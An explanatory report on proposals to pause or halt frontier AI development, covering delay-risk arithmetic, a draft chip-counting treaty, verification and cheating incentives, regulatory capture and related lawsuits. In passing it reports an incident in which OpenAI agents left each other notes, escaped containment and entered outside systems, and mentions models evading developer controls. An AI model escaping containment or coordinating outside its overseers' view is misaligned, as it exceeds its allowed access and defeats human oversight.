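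Institutions outside the AI companies have the clearest need for calendar time, since adding chips would do little to speed up a legislature. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, for example, would take 18 months to start. Software companies, hospitals and power grids also need time to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, groups resilience to such attacks with alignment research under "preparedness", and considers it an open problem how to tell when there has been enough progress to continue development.

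### A worked example

Suppose that building superintelligence now would carry a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. Each year of delay removes a tenth of whatever remains of that risk, as safety work progresses. But each year also adds one percentage point of risk from rivals and other dangers. These numbers are invented. After T years, the total risk in percent is

R(T) = 20 × 0.9ᵀ + 1 × T

| Years of delay | Left of the original 20 points | Total risk if delay adds 1 point a year | Total risk if delay adds 3 points a year |
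|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 18.0 | 19.0% | 21.0% |
| 3 | 14.6 | 17.6% | 23.6% |
| 5 | 11.8 | 16.8% | 26.8% |
| 7 | 9.6 | 16.6% | 30.6% |
| 10 | 7.0 | 17.0% | 37.0% |

When delay adds one point of risk a year, total risk is lowest after about seven years, at 16.6 percent. Safety work initially removes risk at a rate of about 2.1 points a year (20 × −ln 0.9), but the rate falls as less risk remains, and further delay does harm once the rate drops below one point a year. If delay adds three points a year, it adds risk faster than safety work removes it even at the start, so any delay increases total risk.

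In this example, the two months gained by a 60-to-90-day waiting period would lower the total risk by about 0.2 percentage points. The two weeks gained by Anthropic's 14-day rule would lower it by 0.04 points, and its pretraining delay would lower it by less than 0.01 points.

People arguing about a pause disagree mainly about how much of the risk a year of safety work removes and how much danger a year of delay adds. Belrose thinks a year of safety work removes little of the risk and a partial pause adds a lot, with a further one-time increase from the overhang when the pause ends. Amodei thinks a year of safety work removes much of the risk, but that delay would also add a lot of danger if authoritarian states overtook the United States. Lifland expects the work to take many years and hopes a treaty would keep the added danger low enough to allow that much time.

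The risk that delay adds can vary from year to year. Suppose a country has a one-year lead, so that delay adds half a percentage point of risk in the first year and four points in each later year. Its best choice is to pause for one year, which lowers the total risk to 18.5 percent. A second year would raise it to 20.7 percent. If a treaty kept the added risk at half a point every year, the best pause would last about 14 years and lower the total risk to 11.6 percent. People who agree about how fast safety work progresses can therefore disagree by more than a decade about how long a pause should last, because they have different kinds of pause in mind.

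More productive safety work does not always justify a longer delay. If each year of delay removed 30 percent of the remaining risk and added one percentage point of new risk, the best delay would be about five and a half years, shorter than in the original example, and the total risk would fall to 8.3 percent.

### People alive today and future generations

These calculations estimate which delay has the lowest risk and leave out the benefits people lose while they wait. How much those benefits matter depends on whose lives count.

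In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the view of a utilitarian who gives future people the same weight as present ones. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose about 1 percent of that future. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save about as much, so it would justify a delay of about that length. On this view, governments should choose the delay with the lowest existential risk, since the lost years hardly matter. But they should also avoid a permanent halt, because it could lose most of the future's value.

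Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) counts only the interests of people who already exist. Almost all of them will die within a century, and he thinks a superintelligence that worked well could extend their lives enormously. In a simple case, people have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 years with it. Building it immediately then increases their life expectancy if

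(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

where p is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any p below about 97 percent. Bostrom compares the decision to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal.

The 97 percent figure comes from comparing superintelligence now with no superintelligence. People alive today may still prefer to wait a while if waiting makes it safer. When Bostrom includes progress in safety, the best course in his models is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system.

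In the worked example with one added point a year, the best delay for people alive today is also short, at two or three years. About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year. With no delay, 80 of every 100 people now alive would live to benefit from a safe superintelligence. A delay of two or three years raises that number to about 80.6, but a delay of seven years lowers it to 79.2 because the extra deaths during the wait outweigh the gain in safety. Someone who gives full weight to future generations would still wait seven years.

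The case for speed weakens if the benefits are smaller. If superintelligence raised average remaining life from 40 years to 60, building it immediately would be better than never building it only if the chance of it killing everyone were below one third. Bostrom's calculation also leaves out what people alive today may care about besides their own survival, such as their descendants. Nor does it settle whether a company may impose such a risk on people who have not agreed to it.

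### When faster progress could be safer

The economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell give a different argument against delay in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). Some technologies, such as engineered pathogens, create a danger that lasts until people develop better defences, so slowing all technology would leave people exposed for longer. If such a danger carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year and lasts 20 years, the total chance is about 18 percent. If faster progress brings the defences in 10 years, the total is a little under 10 percent.

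Aschenbrenner and Trammell also expect richer societies to spend more on safety, because as people become richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose in a catastrophe. With good policy, the yearly risk of catastrophe therefore rises at first and falls later, and faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner.

Aschenbrenner and Trammell's argument is weaker when the danger comes from speed itself, such as when a company trains a powerful new model before anyone can test it properly. Suppose the yearly danger is proportional to vᵏ, where v is the speed of progress. A given amount of progress takes time proportional to 1 ÷ v, so the total danger is proportional to vᵏ⁻¹. Faster progress lowers the total if k is less than 1 and raises it if k is greater than 1. Nobody has estimated k for AI. Aschenbrenner and Trammell acknowledge that risks created by acceleration,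 and failures of policy, can reverse their conclusion.

The worked example includes both kinds of danger. The original 20 points of risk come from building superintelligence, and safety work can reduce them before anyone builds it. Part of the one point that each year of delay adds comes from other dangers, which a safe superintelligence might help to end. Alexander estimates that without AI, those dangers carry a greater than 50 percent chance of self-destruction or severe decline within a century, or at least 0.7 percent a year if spread evenly. If delay added only that much risk, the best delay in the example would be between ten and eleven years. If these dangers develop as slowly as he expects, they would add less risk in the next decade, and the best delay would be longer unless risk from rivals offset the difference.

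## Whether a halt could be verified, sustained and ended

A halt of seven or fourteen years would probably outlast the leaders who agreed to it. Neither the United States nor China would keep to it for long without good evidence that the other was doing the same. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. A government might want to verify the size of a rival's training run, the safety tests a company applied, or the number of chips a country has. Under recent proposals, this information would be gathered at data centres, chip factories and AI companies.

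### A treaty that counts chips

The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI. Lifland links to it as his example of Plan S in his reply to Amodei. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, each with a veto. A technical body under the council would track chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits.

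Other countries would also have to join the halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. Countries that did not join could not get chips that might contribute to superintelligence, and might face sanctions.

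The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to hand over its code and give supervised access to its data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of models that predate the treaty would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP, so that companies could not keep improving them through large amounts of reinforcement learning.

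| Training compute in FLOP | Limit or model |
|---|---|
| 10²² | Inspectors must approve and monitor larger runs |
| 10²³ | Limit on further training of models older than the treaty |
| 10²⁴ | Limit on all training |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3 |
| 4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on V3 |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI |
| 10²⁵ | Threshold in the European Union's AI Act |
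| About 5 × 10²⁶ | GPT-6 Astra (rough estimate) |

The Astra figure is based on an estimate by William Fithian of Berkeley, who told Nautilus that the training run probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months. If 100,000 chips each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for five months, the total would be about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The true number is probably higher, since newer chips are faster. The treaty would therefore ban even runs about 500 times smaller than those that produce today's best models.

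Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, though they would rather restrict models by ability. They also wanted a margin in case algorithms improved. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that already exceeded the limit in mid-2025. The technical body could make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology.

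To enforce the limits, each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which is why few individuals own that many. At full theoretical speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. At a more realistic speed, the larger run would take about five years.

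Governments would search for chips using sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. They would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Inspectors would need continuing physical access at first, because nobody has yet built tamper-resistant devices that can reliably report what a chip is doing.

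The coalition would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think a compute limit would soon fail without such a ban. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for governments to interview and keep track of. Developers of medium-sized models could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had been doing secret research.

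Members would respond to violations with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions and, if these failed, by disrupting the project. Under the draft, they would assume that anyone who exceeded the training limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence. This assumption would help them act quickly, but it would also make a mistaken accusation very dangerous.

### Chips that cannot train

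The treaty would leave millions of chips in working order. A government that abandoned it openly could start a large training run almost at once, and other countries would have little time to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that if countries dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild.

In an October 2026 working paper, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a "hardwired pause", which would gradually remove the chips that can train frontier models. Manufacturers would switch from making these chips to making inference-only chips, which restrict some of the operations that training requires. Some of the new chips could have a single approved model built into their circuits. Governments would retire the old chips as the new ones became available.

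The plan depends on controlling very few companies. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only supplier of extreme-ultraviolet machines, and shipping each one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML gets its mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. *AI breakout time*, a LessWrong post, points out that investigators can trace a $400 million purchase much more easily than a $40,000 one. This control would weaken if China made its own machines.

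Fithian, his co-author Wesley Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen write in Mint that a hardwired pause could last "a decade or more". They say this depends partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient, because a secret project would need fewer chips each year. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. A project with N hidden chips can complete a run with M times Astra's effective compute, in the same number of months, after

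t = ln(100,000 × M ÷ N) ÷ ln a

where t is in years and a is the yearly improvement in training efficiency.

| Efficiency gain per year | Years until a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match Astra | Years until 1,000 hidden chips could match Astra | Years until 1,000 hidden chips could reach 1,000 times Astra's effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (invented, if research limits work well) | 15.3 | 11.4 | 28.4 |
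| 3× (long-run estimate) | 5.7 | 4.2 | 10.5 |
| 10× (Ho's central guess) | 2.7 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 60× (top of MIRI's range) | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 |

A secret copy of Astra would not advance the frontier, so the last column is the best guide to how long a hardwired pause could last. It could plausibly last a decade if efficiency triples every year, but not if it rises tenfold a year. Researchers would probably make slower progress during a pause because they could not test their ideas in large runs. However, effective compute at the frontier has been growing about 50-fold a year, and at that pace a model with 1,000 times Astra's effective compute would be less than two years ahead of it.

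Governments would also have to control the old chips until they could replace them. Fithian told Nautilus that the tools for checking whether those chips are training a model are still under development. He is optimistic because a violation would have to be very large to matter. Buyers of expensive chips leave sales and tax records, and he says all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. He and his co-authors still warn that the pause might fail without a complete enough count of existing chips.

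Even a complete switch to inference-only chips would leave developers one way to make AI more capable. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how they can get much better results from an existing model by letting it reason for longer, sampling many answers, or having it work as an agent. Factories would keep adding chips for this purpose during a hardwired pause. Governments could choose which models the chips ran, but they would need another rule to limit the computing power used for each task.

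### Inspectors inside the companies

Some researchers think a slowdown could at first be verified through interviews and ordinary computer records. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which the United States and China would place inspectors in each other's frontier companies. The inspectors could question employees and read internal messages, code, work logs and records of chip use. They could search this material with AI agents but could not change anything.

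Inspectors with this much access could enforce more precise rules than a compute limit. They could stop AI agents from doing research on their own, limit how long agents worked without supervision, or allow further training only for safety and a few useful purposes. They could also check the reinforcement-learning tasks a company was preparing to see which abilities it was trying to improve.

One objection to inspections is that inspectors would learn trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja answer that governments can already steal most of them through hacking and bribery. But American companies are improving their security, and ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that following American work saves Chinese developers about seven months. Chinese inspectors would therefore probably learn more of value than American ones. The United States might accept losing part of its lead in return for reliable knowledge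 of what Chinese companies were doing.

Inspectors could also miss what the company's own staff had missed. OpenAI's employees saw the notes its agents had left one another before the Hugging Face break-in but did not understand them. A large training run would be much harder to overlook. To find projects a country had not declared, Choussat and Khoja would compare chipmakers' sales records with the chips at known sites, and use satellite images and electricity data to look for other data centres. Their plan needs a chip count too, though it could start before the count was complete.

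A lighter version would begin with independent audits of how companies divide their computing power. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting capability research to 15 percent of that computing power from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI research by a year. They would use that year to set up a more durable agreement. The auditors would need to know what the chips were doing but could see far less of a company's research.

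Finke describes proposals for another approach, in which countries would jointly hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them could stop development by withholding its key. A government could then respond to cheating immediately, without waiting for sanctions to work. But it would have to let a rival switch off infrastructure that its own economy relied on. Finke does not assume that countries would have this system.

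### Where verification could fail

All these plans depend on finding hidden chips. *Is a pause enforceable* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and treats detecting hidden capacity as the problem that determines whether enforcement works. New chips are easier to track because they come from a few factories. Smuggled chips may have no reliable records, and governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres. Nvidia has had difficulty accounting for shipments to Megaspeed, which suggests that a complete count would be hard even with the manufacturer's help.

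A count of large clusters could also miss a model trained across many small ones. The draft treaty addresses this by treating chips that work together on a task as one cluster, wherever they are. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or asking internet providers to watch for suspicious traffic. Each of these steps would require governments to monitor more computers unrelated to frontier AI.

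The research ban is probably the weakest part of the treaty, because inspectors can count chips but cannot detect new ideas. Interviews and whistleblowers would help as long as progress depended on a few thousand well-known people. They would help much less if AI agents took over the research, because a government could then run a secret programme with very few employees for inspectors to interview.

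Critics think the spread of knowledge makes a halt futile. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* gives the example of a US Commerce Department order that made Anthropic suspend its best models in June 2026. The company had to switch them off for every user, and it pointed out that people could already reproduce the vulnerability with rival systems. This is a strong objection to recalling a dangerous capability that several companies already have, but a weaker one to banning new training, because knowing how to build a more powerful model is of little use without the chips.

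### Whether a later halt would be harder

Peter Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, argues that governments are gradually losing the ability to restrain AI. *The Closing Window* sorts the ways this could happen into four categories: governments lose track of chips, training limits stop working, dangerous models are created, and political support falls.

Several current trends could make a halt harder to verify and sustain. Legal sales and smuggling are spreading chips to more places. Companies publish methods for training one model across distant data centres, and they are racing to automate AI research. They are also building more capable models, and nobody could later prove that every copy had been deleted. The parameters of the best open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, and training leaves many copies on different machines.

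Barnett considers some of these changes much harder to reverse than others. Governments could improve chip monitoring or persuade a reluctant country to accept inspections, but they could hardly make researchers forget a more efficient algorithm or retrieve a dangerous model after its release. A company may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, whereas someone with a copy can run it on a few. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to control inference as well as training, and so monitor far more computers.

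His definition of a dangerous model includes one that can greatly speed up the development of a more harmful successor. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) similarly says that authorities may need to restrict inference to prevent uncontrolled automated research. Anthropic's internal models may be getting close to this point, given METR's guess that AI accounted for most of the recent acceleration in the company's progress. If so, the treaty is already out of date in one respect, since it would place few restrictions on running existing models.

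Some trends could make a halt easier to verify. Chip tracking may soon become more common, given the bill before Congress and Nvidia's new software requirement. Tools for checking how chips are used may also improve. Governments could therefore become better at finding chips even as each chip becomes more useful for training.

Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is. His argument for acting early would be just as strong in any year, so it cannot show that a halt is urgent now. It better supports inexpensive preparation. He recommends building location tracking into new chips, keeping the supply chain concentrated, and renting computing power to small users instead of selling them chips. Governments could do all of this without deciding to halt AI.

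### Why states might cheat or leave

A halt could become harder to sustain even if everyone obeyed it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two countries and finds that both can benefit from lower risk and lower development costs. But each still has an incentive to advance in secret. Compute also continues to grow while the frontier stays still, so a country that cheats in the fifth year catches up with the frontier faster than one that cheats in the first.

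If the stock of chips tripled every year and a country kept hiding 1 percent of its chips, its hidden stock would equal its entire original stock after 4.2 years. Plan A's pause would last longer than that, from 2035 to 2040. A hardwired pause would largely avoid this problem because factories would stop making chips that can train AI models.

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday reply that countries would be playing a repeated game, in which a cheat risks losing the benefits of future cooperation. If cheating successfully is worth G to a country and getting caught costs it L, cheating does not pay as long as the chance of detection exceeds

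G ÷ (G + L)

Suppose, for illustration, that a cheater gains 10 if undetected (G) and loses 40 if caught (L). Inspectors then need a 20 percent chance of catching cheating to deter it. If growing computing power raises G to 40, they need a 50 percent chance. Better algorithms would also make cheating harder to detect, so inspections would have to improve throughout the halt just to deter cheating as well as they did at the start.

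The limit has to keep falling as algorithms improve, so slow rule changes could also weaken a halt. The draft treaty lets the head of the technical body change a limit immediately when waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. China or the United States could weaken the halt by refusing to update the limit.

### Who decides when it ends

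Finke examined agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None specifies exactly when its purpose would be achieved and the whole treaty would end. Most deal mainly with how a country may leave. Companies and governments would want to know what conditions would end an AI halt, but its negotiators would have few examples to copy.

Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems and agreed that their methods worked. The world would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI. Finke considers a wider range of conditions, and the ratings in the table are his.

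| Condition for raising or ending the limit | How well it reflects the danger | How easily countries could check it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Poorly | Easily | Companies prepare for a rapid restart |
| Safety research and society's defences improve enough | Well | Fairly easily | Governments disagree about how much is enough |
| No serious AI incidents occur | Fairly well | Easily | Someone causes an incident to prolong the halt |
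| A joint international AI project exists | Fairly well | Easily | A country prolongs the halt by refusing to join |
| An extraordinary event lets a country withdraw | Poorly | With difficulty | Other countries dispute its reasons |

Progress in safety is the condition closest to the purpose of a halt, but a test of it can mislead. Finke describes a system that professional testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours, and none of them got harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Companies with billions of dollars at stake would have a strong incentive to meet the wording of a condition without meeting its purpose.

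Researchers would also need evidence about models above the limit, which the halt is meant to stop anyone from training. The draft treaty's exception for safety tests could let them train a few. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could openly use chips capable of training models. Without an exception like these, governments would have to judge the safety of stronger models by studying only weaker ones.

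A council of experts could judge the results, but Finke doubts that governments would let it decide alone. Its members might be more or less cautious than the countries they served, or might weigh unemployment and rogue AI differently. He recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the limit. These conditions would need the countries' acceptance. If the countries could not accept them, they could agree to extend the halt for two years or let it end.

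Under Finke's plan, the halt ends unless governments agree to continue it, whereas the draft treaty keeps it in place until the United States and China both agree to relax it. Under the treaty, China could therefore refuse to raise the limit until it got better chips or lower tariffs, and the United States could make demands of its own. Under Finke's plan, a country that wants to resume could make similar demands in exchange for agreeing to continue the halt.

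Governments might hesitate to end a pause even if they believed the danger had passed. Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that people could foresee a sudden jump in AI capability when the limit was lifted, and extend the pause to avoid it. The jump would then be even larger the next time they considered ending the pause. Raising the limit in small steps would help. So would a hardwired pause, because companies would need years to build up a new stock of training chips.

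Countries would also want a way out in an emergency, such as a country outside the agreement suddenly building enough data centres to catch up. Finke recommends letting a member withdraw with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. If the departing country then needed four to six months for a run of Astra's size, the others would have eight to ten months to react, provided it did not start early.

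He would leave out the right to withdraw if no one outside the treaty had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, since earlier treaties show how countries can use that right. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still do not accept its withdrawal as legitimate. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing possible attacks by terrorists and rogue states. But a government that could never leave might refuse to join, or might start a secret programme in case it changed its mind.

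## Who would gain power under strict controls

Critics fear that strict controls would replace the danger from AI with a danger from the people enforcing them. A government that can find every large group of chips and stop people from using them could use that power for other purposes. Companies that help write the rules could use them against competitors, and countries that control the chip supply could decide who else may train AI models.

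### Governments and the fear of permanent tyranny

The best-known form of this objection comes from Belrose, who fears that enforcing a global pause would lead to permanent tyranny. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, she counts such a tyranny as an existential catastrophe but leaves the detailed argument to other participants in the 2023 debate.

Matthew Barnett concludes, with some uncertainty, that halting AI for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. Governments have never managed to close every tax haven, because a country that undercuts the others attracts their capital, and a country that broke an AI halt could gain far more. Training also gets cheaper over time. By one estimate of how much the human brain computes, developers might eventually train human-level AI with 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in a draft treaty. That much computation cost about $1 million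 in 2023. To enforce the halt, a global police state might have to fight countries that refused to join and suppress research that people normally regard as free speech.

In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. The ban they propose would apply to governments too, so no state could use it to build a superintelligence. They also think it would barely affect most people, because cutting-edge AI still takes a huge number of specialised chips.

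*But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips* suggests that an individual might be allowed eight unmonitored H100 chips. Nine would cost at least $270,000, so few people would exceed the limit.

That argument is convincing for the first years of a halt, but it would weaken as chips became cheaper. At the same price, eight H100s cost about $240,000. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 percent a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the same computing power will cost $2,000 after about 12 years (ln 120 ÷ ln 1.49), and the limit will apply to home computers. Better algorithms would add to the problem. If training became three times as efficient each year, regulators would have to cut the limit to less than one H100 after two years to keep it equally strict. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to restrict research and chip improvements as well. They admit that AI will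 not need enormous computing power forever, since people could learn more efficient methods by studying existing models.

Past bans are only partly reassuring. Governments have prevented human cloning without watching people at home. But the Soviet Union secretly kept making biological weapons after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, and the convention survived. People who believe that one superintelligence would kill everyone could not tolerate a single such violation, so they would have a reason to keep adding surveillance.

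The blogger thedavidsj argues in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* that the comparison with nuclear controls has another weakness. Officials can track uranium without monitoring anyone who uses the electricity it generates, but AI chips are general-purpose, so officials would have to look at what people compute to tell a dangerous task from a harmless one. The blogger, who played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a technical way to block only the dangerous tasks while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

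The inference-only chips proposed for a hardwired pause might be a partial answer. If a chip cannot practically train a model, nobody has to check whether its owner is training one. But such chips would also prevent harmless training and would not stop dangerous uses of existing models.

Even a small yearly risk of tyranny could make the best delay much shorter. In the earlier worked example, with one point of added risk a year, the best delay was about seven years. If enforcement added another half point a year from the risk of tyranny, the best delay would be about three years and would lower the total risk only from 20 percent to 19.1 percent. thedavidsj thinks a permanent tyranny could be worse than no future at all. Someone who counted it as twice as bad as the other catastrophes would wait only about six months.

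### Whether the leading companies would profit

Amodei's September essay asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that rival companies could discuss safety. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he sees the regulations they want as barriers to entry. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules. By October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging" (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

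Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Leading AI companies could benefit from strict controls in two ways. Audits and tests cost a small company a larger share of its revenue, so they discourage newcomers. And if the leading companies slow down together, each can spend less on competing without losing customers to the others.

The first worry applies less to Amodei's proposed law because it exempts smaller companies, though a challenger that reached the frontier would bear the full cost of complying. A pause on every leading company would also let the companies just behind them catch up. Gomez has his own interest in the debate, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticises.

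Companies' sacrifices are better evidence of their motives than their written statements. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are competing for market dominance ahead of stock market listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. That makes it plausible that OpenAI's September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, as the company complained. A joint slowdown would remove most of that disadvantage, so a company could support one out of concern for safety or to ease competitive pressure.

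### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. The complaint relies on the employees' July statement, Amodei's essay, and the endorsements that Altman, Musk and Hassabis gave the essay the same day (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Nor do they object to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

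The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, which raises problems under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Existing protections for joint research cover only part of this legal risk.

Public endorsements are fairly weak evidence of an agreement, because each company could have decided separately to support the idea. Private talks could matter more. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to do so. His statement doesn't show that the companies discussed how fast to develop AI.

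Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that a judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case. As of early December, the court does not appear to have ruled on whether the companies broke the law.

Four non-profits filed a suit with the opposite aim on 12 November. They asked a San Francisco court to stop the same four companies and Meta from developing or deploying new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. If they won a broad order, a judge would be imposing a halt that no legislature had approved.

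### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October, safety advocates accused Anthropic of wanting rules that were too weak. Politico had obtained a draft bill that the company was showing to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes its main terms:

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage.
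- The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.
- The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend one.
- Outside evaluators would register with the department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. AI companies could pay them, but not according to their findings.

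Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that Anthropic's draft bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the bill leaves out harms such as AI-powered fraud. The magazine also reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

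In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi accuses Anthropic of putting its business interests ahead of safety and considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act on enforcement. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, calls the draft "pretty reasonable" but agrees that its emergency shutdown power is weaker and that it gives regulators almost no power to write new rules. He adds that these are the powers a president could most easily abuse against a company he disliked, so someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit them.

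Anthropic has reason to worry about who would gain power under strict controls. The Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026, and in June the federal government made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the company's draft bill in a statement that Zvi disputes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the damage thresholds came from California law, that the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse, and that Anthropic would revise the wording on state laws. The company was also still looking for ways to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a developer picks a lenient evaluator.

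Zvi thinks the thresholds of $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties are too high, since the Hugging Face incident came nowhere near either. Under the draft, OpenAI would have had to report the incident, because its agents had escaped containment and entered outside systems. To suspend the model, however, the government would have had to persuade a judge that far worse harm was imminent.

Ferguson and Zvi suspect different kinds of self-interest. Ferguson fears rules strict enough to keep competitors out, while Zvi fears rules too weak to restrain Anthropic. A law could have both faults if its paperwork were expensive but the government could rarely block a model. The law that Amodei outlined in November would address some of Zvi's criticism by giving the government broader power to block models and leaving more room for state laws.

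### Countries that control the chip supply

thedavidsj argues that whoever controlled the world's supply of AI chips would have great power, because the chips are so important and the controls would have to be so severe. The United States has already traded access to chip technology for minerals and a share of sales revenue. With tighter control, it could demand trade concessions or diplomatic support from any country that wanted to train a model.

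Chinese state media have criticised Amodei's plan on these grounds. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes China Daily calling it a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". China has an interest in saying this because it wants the chips, but the description fits Amodei's coalition fairly well, since its founders would set the admission standards.

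Restricting chip exports gives supplier countries the greatest advantage because they can keep training AI models while their rivals cannot. A worldwide halt would stop the suppliers too, but countries with chip factories could resume fastest if it collapsed. The draft treaty would also let the United States and China each veto any relaxation.

Most other countries cannot train a frontier model today, so a halt would take away an option few of them could use. They already depend on foreign models, and the June order showed how suddenly another government can cut off access.

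### How much power a race would concentrate

Racing without restrictions would concentrate power too. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, points out that AI systems are getting larger and more expensive, so the few parties that can afford them might capture all the economic value they create. The essay warns that the "default path" could be for power to concentrate in a few organisations, or in the AI itself.

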